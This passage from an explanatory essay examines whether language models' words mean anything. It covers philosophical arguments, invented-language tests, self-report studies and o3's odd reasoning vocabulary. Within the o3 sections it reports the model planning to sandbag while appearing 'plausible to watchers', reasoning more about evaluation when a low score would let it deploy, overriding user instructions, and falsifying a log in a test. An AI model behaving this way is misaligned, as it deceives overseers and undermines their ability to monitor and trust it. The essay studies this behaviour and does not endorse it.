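Some of the expected answers are also open to dispute. In one text, Steve hugged Molly and Molly kissed Donna, and the question was whether anyone had kissed Molly. The expected answer was "no", but the text leaves open whether someone did, so "we aren't told" would be a reasonable reply. All seven models are now several generations old, so the study is best read as a record of what chatbots did in 2023.

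Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, reached the opposite conclusion by testing models on invented languages. "Stochastic parrot" comes from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender and others, and people often use it for the view that models only recombine surface patterns, such as which words tend to occur near which. This view is hard to test because sensible text usually follows familiar patterns too. Zimmerman and colleagues therefore described rules for fictional languages that combine rare features with features found in no known language, and gave no examples of correct output. A model that followed the most familiar word patterns would tend to break the rules.

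They ran five model configurations 50 times on each rule, mostly with three wordings of the prompt. Some tasks tested whether the models treated words that merely appeared in the prompt differently from words they were told to use. In others, the models had to ignore a familiar similarity in meaning or translate a sentence into the new language. For every reported rule, at least one model clearly followed it, and a few translations matched the answer key exactly. Llama, which had no instruction training, showed weaker effects.

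This is good evidence that surface patterns don't explain everything, because those patterns favoured the wrong answer. It is weaker evidence about what does explain the behaviour. The researchers note that no sharp line separates surface patterns from abstract ones, so a determined sceptic can always describe success as matching a more abstract pattern. The published results are preliminary and cover only part of a set of 14 rules. Zimmerman and colleagues claim only that some abstraction based on meaning exists, not that the models understand as people do.

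### Whether a model trained on text can mean anything

Some philosophers and linguists hold that no such result could show that a model's words have meaning. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn meaning, which they define as a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate. A model that sees only text never observes those intentions, which concern things outside language.

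To illustrate this, they imagine two people stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an undersea cable. An intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it learns which messages tend to follow which, and one day it cuts the cable and starts replying itself. This may work for ordinary chat. Then one islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon from sticks. Bender and Koller say the octopus can't help, because it has no idea what bears or sticks are.

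As a prediction about behaviour, this has held up poorly, since current chatbots readily give advice about bears. Bender and Koller can reply that much more text lets the octopus bluff for longer, and that they never defined meaning as giving good answers. Many current models also learn from images, so they are not trained on form alone.

The distributional hypothesis, that words which occur in similar contexts have related meanings, makes text look more promising as a source of meaning. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, traces it to the linguists Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth in the 1950s. Firth drew on Ludwig Wittgenstein's view that a word's meaning lies in its use, not in the object it stands for. Zimmerman, Hudon and colleagues (2024), in *Tokens, the oft-overlooked appetizer*, argue that language models have shown how much about language can be learned from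 the contexts in which words occur. Models receive only sequences of symbols, so whatever they learn about language must be recoverable from such sequences. Millière notes that older distributional methods captured the content of nouns and verbs well but did poorly with logical inference and function words. "Some", "all" and "only" are function words, so the files test is more demanding than a test of whether a model associates "dog" with "bark".

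Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill gave the philosophical defence in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022). They hold that much of a concept's meaning lies in its relations to other concepts. Reference can't account for all meaning, because many meaningful words, such as "justice", have no clear object. A model could learn many of the relations between concepts from text. But they also say that nobody can tell from a model's architecture or training data whether it has done so, and that researchers have to examine how its internal states relate to one another. Even on this sympathetic view, a behavioural test provides indirect evidence.

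In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024), Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen defend the view that a language model's words may refer to things in the world. Suppose ants crawling over sand trace the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete." They have said nothing about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano. A person who writes the same sentence has said something false about him (Kurt Gödel proved it), even if they know nothing else about Peano. Many philosophers explain the difference by the history of the person's use of the name, which goes back through other people's uses to Peano himself. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a model may resemble the person more than the ants, because its training text came from people whose words already referred to things.

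Opponents can object that a model must also intend to use the name as others do, which brings the argument back to intentions. If Mandelkern and Linzen are right, reference requires very little understanding. Putnam admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, yet his word "elm" still referred to elms. So a model could fail every question about Peano and still refer to him. These philosophers disagree about whether models mean anything, but a pair of prompts can't settle the question on any of their views. The pair can only show part of a word's role.

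### A warning from research on apes

Researchers have overestimated such evidence before. In the 1970s, several teams taught sign language to chimpanzees and reported that the animals were using it to express themselves. In the best-known story, a chimpanzee named Washoe signed "water" and "bird" on seeing a swan, and many people took this to be a new compound word. Herbert Terrace pointed out that she might have named the water and then the bird. He had hoped to show that his own chimpanzee, Nim, could form sentences, but when he examined the recordings in 1979, he found that Nim was often imitating signs his teachers had just made.

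In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues compare the work on apes with research on whether AI models "scheme", or secretly pursue goals their developers don't want. They find in the AI research the same faults that damaged the ape research: researchers attributed human traits too readily, relied too much on anecdotes, and lacked a clear theory of what they were looking for.

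An apt remark from a model is as hard to interpret as Washoe's signs for "water" and "bird" when she saw a swan. That one occasion can't show whether "water bird" was a compound. To find out, researchers would need to know how often she made the two signs together when there was a bird on dry land, or water and no bird. The production test for "some" makes the corresponding comparison by counting how often the model writes the word when every file is gone.

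## Disputed cases: unusual reasoning vocabulary and reports about the self

People disagree about how literally to take a model's words when they don't fit their usual meanings, or when they do but seem to claim too much. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, wrote about "watchers" and "vantage" in its chains of thought, and sometimes repeated "disclaim" and "illusions" until the text made no sense. Many models will also state which of two names they prefer, how happy a £10 win would make them, or whether they would give in to a user's pressure.

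### How o3's vocabulary changed during training

*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) tracks some of the odd words through one stage of o3's training, before safety training. In this stage, o3 practised difficult tasks through reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat what it did in successful attempts. Schoen works at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, and Nitishinskaya works at OpenAI.

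They ran saved copies of o3 from different points in training on the same five simulated situations. For the words "reward", "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator", they measured how often each referred to something outside the story, such as a monitor or a grader. All four words were rare at first, but o3 used them more as training went on, and a larger share of the uses referred to something outside the story.

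The post on OpenAI's blog puts "disclaim", "illusions" and "overshadows" in a separate group of words that sometimes appear when reasoning degenerates. They were easy to find because o3 uses them far more often than they appear on ordinary web pages. "Watchers" took extensive manual review to spot, presumably because it usually makes sense in context. The published evidence of a change in meaning covers words like "watchers", but not "vantage" or "disclaim".

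The meaning of "Redwood", from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, seems to have widened in a similar way. Across the five situations, o3 wrote it more often than "OpenAI", and apparently used it for almost anything connected with safety or testing. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, noted that GPT-5 sometimes correctly inferred that it was in a test but wrongly attributed the test to Redwood Research. If GPT-5 also uses "Redwood" in its reasoning to mean something like "safety testers", it may not have been mistaken.

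The researchers also ran a context pair in which both versions told the model it was taking a test. In one, a score above a threshold would prevent its deployment, and in the other, a score below the same threshold would. Over training, o3 came to write significantly more about being evaluated, but only in the version that gave it a reason to do badly. Recognising a test can't explain the difference, because both versions announced it. The pair shows that the incentive affects how much o3 writes about evaluation, but not what "watchers" means or whether writing the word affects what the model does next.

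*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) attributes such changes in reasoning models to reinforcement learning on novel reasoning tasks, with rewards based on answers that a program can check. The long loops of "disclaim" and "illusions" may have a different origin. A researcher who studied o3 has since reported that these loops were much rarer before the model's safety training.

### Changed meaning, habit or filler

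*Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025) lists six possible explanations for such words. One is that the model has given them new meanings that help it work. In one transcript, o3 planned to do a task badly while appearing "plausible to watchers", which makes sense if "watchers" means anyone who might check its work. If the model needs the information these words carry, removing them should make its performance much worse.

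The words may instead be a habit. Reinforcement learning strengthens everything in a successful attempt, including the accidental repetition of a word, so the repetition may return whenever the model reasons in a similar way. If so, removing the words should have little or no effect on the model's performance.

The unusual words could also be useful filler. A model that is stuck on a problem can't stop writing to take a break, but it may get unstuck by producing nonsense until its old line of thought is far back in the text. In that case, the model needs some filler, but other words should work just as well.

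The argument for a new meaning is strongest where a word fits the grammar of its sentence. In one transcript, o3 wrote "This overshadows user instruction", and the surrounding text shows that "overshadows" means roughly "overrides". Loops, in which the same phrase keeps recurring, provide the best argument against a new meaning. According to one count on the discussion forum LessWrong, 100 of the 114 uses of "marinade" in one set of transcripts came in the phrase "they parted disclaim marinade". Similarly, the English word "kith" hardly occurs outside "kith and kin", so there is little point in asking what it contributes by itself.

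Different explanations may therefore hold for different words, or for the same word in different places. In a comment under 1a3orn's post, a researcher who writes as Jozdien suggests an intermediate view, in which the meaning of the strange words plays no part in the reasoning, but each extra token gives the model another round of computation. Jozdien expects that removing the words would reduce performance slightly, and warns that some of the loss could come from giving the model text unlike its own.

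A model's written reasoning can be only loosely related to its answers. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) trained models on grade-school mathematics problems, in some cases with the worked reasoning swapped between problems. One model answered 82 per cent of familiar problems correctly, although all the reasoning it wrote belonged to other problems. But models trained on correct reasoning did far better on problems that needed more steps, so the content of the reasoning still mattered. The paper treats written reasoning as observed behaviour, and argues that inferring the mechanism behind it requires counterfactual tests, in which researchers change the text and see what else changes.

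### The word-replacement trial

A LessWrong user tried a similar test on o3, asking for a new type of sudoku puzzle and inserting strings of o3's odd words, such as "marinade disclaim illusions", into the request. The model designed the puzzle without commenting on them. When the user substituted other words, such as "glitch", "quantum" and "buffer", o3 commented on the word salad in its reasoning, and the new words influenced its output. The user tentatively concluded that the odd words are padding that pushes the model's internal state in some direction without having a meaning.

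The post gives the two prompts, but not the version of o3, the settings, the date or the number of runs. The replacement words differ from the originals in more than one way. "Glitch", "quantum" and "buffer" suggest a theme for a puzzle, while "disclaim" and "marinade" don't. One "disclaim" was misspelt, so the model received different tokens from the ones it generates.

Another user sent the second prompt again, and this time o3 mentioned the added words only once, as a wish for "a more glitchy feel". This user also tried near-synonyms, such as "renounce" for "disclaim", and o3 briefly took them as a request to renounce references. Neither user could be sure what o3 had written in its reasoning, because outsiders see only a summary.

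The response task is a bigger problem than any of these gaps. The dispute is about words that o3 writes while it reasons, but both users put the words into a request. Chatbots often receive stray pasted text and should usually ignore it. o3 could ignore "disclaim" in a sudoku request and still depend on it in its own reasoning.

### A pair design that could separate the readings

A better test would apply the replacement design described earlier to passages of o3's own reasoning that contain one of the odd words. Each explanation predicts a different pattern in how the model continues.

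| Change to the reasoning | If the word has a new meaning | If it is a habit | If it is useful filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| A paraphrase of the supposed meaning | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| An unrelated word with as many tokens | Large change | Little change | Little change |
| Deletion | Large change | Little change | Worse performance |

What to measure depends on the word. For "watchers", a test could measure whether the model goes on to break a rule, and for the loops, whether it gets the right answer.

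An unrelated word might disturb the model wherever it appears, so the tester should make the same changes to ordinary words in the same passages. In an invented example, o3 has been told not to use code and has written that watchers will see if it does. It then obeys in 80 per cent of continuations. Replacing "watchers" with "monitors" gives 78 per cent, and replacing it with "gardeners" gives 55. Replacing an ordinary word with a synonym gives 79 per cent, and replacing it with an unrelated word gives 56. The gap between the synonym and the unrelated word is 23 points in both cases, so "watchers" affects the model's behaviour about as much as an ordinary word does. If "gardeners" had given 77 per cent, the tester would conclude that the word was not affecting the model's behaviour.

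A further step would test whether the word's meaning is stable across situations. The tester writes a paraphrase of the word using passages from some situations, then tries it in passages from others. A word that needs a new paraphrase every time has no single meaning, even if each use matters. As with the log in the files test, the rest of the passage should not give the same information as the word.

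Only OpenAI or its partners can run this test on o3, since nobody else can read or edit its full reasoning. OpenAI's largest open-weight model would not be an easy substitute, because the researchers did not find the odd vocabulary there. Even a perfect result would show only how the word affects later text. To find out whether o3 represents "watchers" and "monitors" in the same way, researchers would have to compare the internal states that the two words produce.

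### Whether a self-description is about the model

In one of the transcripts that 1a3orn quotes, o3 repeats "vantage", "escalate" and "disclaim" more than ten times and then writes "Ok I'm going insane" and "Let's step back". "Ok I'm going insane" could be a report of distress, or an idiom that people use when they are stuck. A tester could replace it with "This isn't working" and count how often the model still stops repeating the words. If the rate stayed the same, the phrase would have the same role as an ordinary remark about lack of progress, but the test would not show whether any distress accompanied it.

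Reports about behaviour are easier to check, because testers can measure the behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar asked models to predict their own test results. One test measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user pushes back, separately for each academic subject. Blandfort and Pawar correlated the predicted rates with the measured ones. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would never give in, in any subject.

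The main comparison is an expression pair, with one question about "you" and the other about capable AI agents in general. The researchers also varied how much information the models had.

| What the model saw | Correlation when asked about itself | Correlation when asked about AI agents in general |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 |

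Asking a model about itself did not improve the predictions at either level of information. When a model was shown its own results under other conditions, its predictions correlated at 0.19 with its behaviour, compared with 0.28 for a different model shown the same results. Averaging the other models' measured behaviour, without asking the target model anything, gave a correlation of 0.53.

Another comparison may exaggerate the point because it sets an average of many models' answers against one model's answers, and an average contains less noise. The average of what the other models said about themselves correlated at 0.35 with a model's behaviour, compared with 0.24 for the model's own answers. Comparing single models is fairer, and the difference then almost disappears. A model's answers correlated at 0.27 with its own behaviour and at 0.25 with other models' behaviour.

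The one clear effect of the word "you" was that models rated themselves more favourably than AI agents in general. On the six tests where a high rate is harmful, they gave themselves rates 15 points lower when they had only a description, and 9 points lower when they saw the questions. On the test of ability, where a high rate is good, they rated themselves higher. Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the results, and describe it as exploratory evidence of a flattering bias.

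This result shows that "I" and "you" make these answers more flattering but add little information about the particular model. The "I" may still refer to the model. A new teacher who describes himself entirely in clichés about teachers is still talking about himself, though his head teacher would learn little from it.

Some evidence points the other way. After Blandfort and Pawar accounted for the other models' behaviour, a model's predictions from the exact questions still correlated weakly with its own behaviour (0.12, 95 per cent interval 0.05 to 0.20). They warn that this could come from reading the questions well. The comparison between larger and smaller models was also too imprecise to rule out a modest improvement with size.

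A stronger test would be to train a copy of a model to give in more often on history than on chemistry, without ever describing this in words, and ask both questions before and after. If only the answer about "you" changed, and the model now said it gave in more on history, generic knowledge of AI assistants could not explain the change. Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that models trained to make risky choices described themselves as more inclined to take risks. This is the best behavioural evidence for taking such statements seriously. When Blandfort and Pawar trained models on records of the models' own behaviour, some narrow predictions improved, but the behaviour also changed, so a model could end up describing how it used to behave.

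### Ratings of gains and losses

When a model rates a £10 win at +40 on a scale from −50 to +50, there is no separate measurement of how the win felt. Marks and Vollberg therefore examined whether the ratings follow a stable pattern and whether they relate to choices. They kept the amounts and the scale the same but varied the context. The ratings rose more steeply with the amount when the model could see other sums or earlier ratings.

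When each sum had its own prompt, all nine chat models' ratings rose slowly as the sum increased. For each model, the researchers fitted a curve in which the rating is proportional to the sum raised to a power ρ. The classic estimate of ρ from people's choices is about 0.88, so a £12 win would count about 37 times as much as a 20p win. For OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, ρ was at most 0.03, so its rating for £12 would be at most about 13 per cent higher than for 20p.

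On these curves, eight of the nine models also rated gains more extremely than equal losses at every amount. Google's Gemini 3 Flash rated wins of £6 to £12 at about +50, but losses of the same size at about −26. People doing the same task rate equal gains and losses about equally strongly, but in their choices losses usually count roughly twice as much as gains. When the models chose between a gamble and a certain amount, losses counted between 0.88 and 1.59 times as much as gains.

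If the ratings expressed the values behind a model's choices, they should help to predict those choices. They did not reliably predict them better than the sums of money alone. Marks and Vollberg don't conclude from this that ratings and choices have separate sources, because a choice always involves a comparison, and comparison also tended to weaken the ratings' bias towards gains.

The context pairs therefore show that "+40" has no fixed role. Part of the change might come from the format, because rating all the sums together means returning a list instead of one number. The ratings also became steeper, though by less, when the model gave one number at a time but could see its earlier answers. A defender of the ratings can reply that people also judge things differently when they see them side by side, and we don't usually conclude that their feelings are unreal.

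Marks and Vollberg use "affect" only for what a model reports. They suggest that the bias towards gains comes partly from ordinary text, where positive emotion words are more common than negative ones. A base model, which had no chat training, showed the same bias, but they treat that result as preliminary because it came from an earlier set of prompts.

A useful next step would be to edit one of the model's earlier ratings. For example, if a model has rated a £5 win at +30, the tester could change the rating to +5 in the conversation and then offer a gamble with a £5 prize. If the model's choices changed, that would show that the written rating plays a part in them.

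### Preferences between names and numbers

Stated preferences also depend on wording. Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, asked models to choose between two numbers, two baby names or two fictional cities, with about 200 pairs in each set. They presented each pair in both orders with each of 50 paraphrases of "Which of these two names do you prefer?", which comes to 20,000 comparisons per model and set.

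Some preferences were strong and common to all five models in the paper. The larger number won between 70 and 79 per cent of the time, and names popular for babies born in 2020 usually beat names that weren't. The title refers to a slight preference for names with soft, rounded sounds. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose whichever name came first 82 per cent of the time, so its choices reflect position more than the names themselves.

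The paraphrases were not always equivalent. When asked which of two names it "would put first", Gemini 2.5 Flash overwhelmingly chose the one that came first in the alphabet. Blumer and colleagues also measured how many of a model's choices contradicted the single ranking that fitted them best. For numbers, the "put first" question produced contradictions in only 0.2 per cent of cases, while asking which number the model would "personally fancy" produced them in a third of cases. The question that had least to do with preference thus produced the most consistent answers, so a consistent ranking may only show that the model has found a rule for sorting.

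The researchers then built minimal pairs for single features, such as whether a number was a multiple of ten. Their statistical model of the original choices predicted the results well (correlation 0.94 for numbers and 0.88 for names). Multiples of ten show why such pairs are necessary. They won only 37 to 52 per cent of the original comparisons, depending on the model, but did much better than chance in the minimal pairs, possibly because numbers ending in zero tend to have a lower digit sum, and the models tended to reject low digit sums in the original comparisons. These figures are hard to reconcile with the claim by Blumer and colleagues that the most important preferences were the same with both methods.

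These results concern how words such as "prefer" and "fancy" function when a model has to choose, and they don't show that the model wants anything. A tester could get better evidence about that by giving the model a task where the choice serves a purpose, such as naming a character in a story it is writing, and checking whether it picks the same names when the prompt doesn't mention preference.

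### Evidence from inside the model

People who take self-reports at face value can point out that human reports are imperfect too. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people often can't say what influenced their behaviour and offer plausible theories instead, yet we still ask people how they feel. The sceptic's best reply is that we have other reasons to think people have feelings, whereas a model trained on vast amounts of text in which people describe their feelings would probably produce similar sentences whether or not it had any. Blandfort and Pawar make a related argument about behaviour, which is that models are trained on a lot of text about AI assistants, and nothing in their usual training rewards them for keeping track of their own tendencies.

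More pairs of prompts won't settle this, because both sides expect the same text. Researchers can instead change a model's internal states directly and check whether its reports change to match. Anthropic's Jack Lindsey reported some success with this method in 2025. For the ratings, researchers could look for an internal signal of how good an outcome is and test whether altering it changes ratings and choices together. They could also test whether a model's answers to questions worded with "prefer", "fancy" and "put first" depend on the same signal. This method would show whether a report depends on the state it seems to describe, but not whether that state feels like anything.

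The same limit applies to a model's remarks about watchers and graders. In one simulated situation that tested whether o3 would falsify a log, reasoning about oversight or rewards appeared in 54.9 per cent of samples before safety training and 2.7 per cent in the released model. Misbehaviour fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent. The model may have learned to behave well for the right reasons, or it may have stopped writing down its reasoning about being watched. OpenAI's researchers could not tell which from the text, and in March 2026 they were still working on a way to tell.
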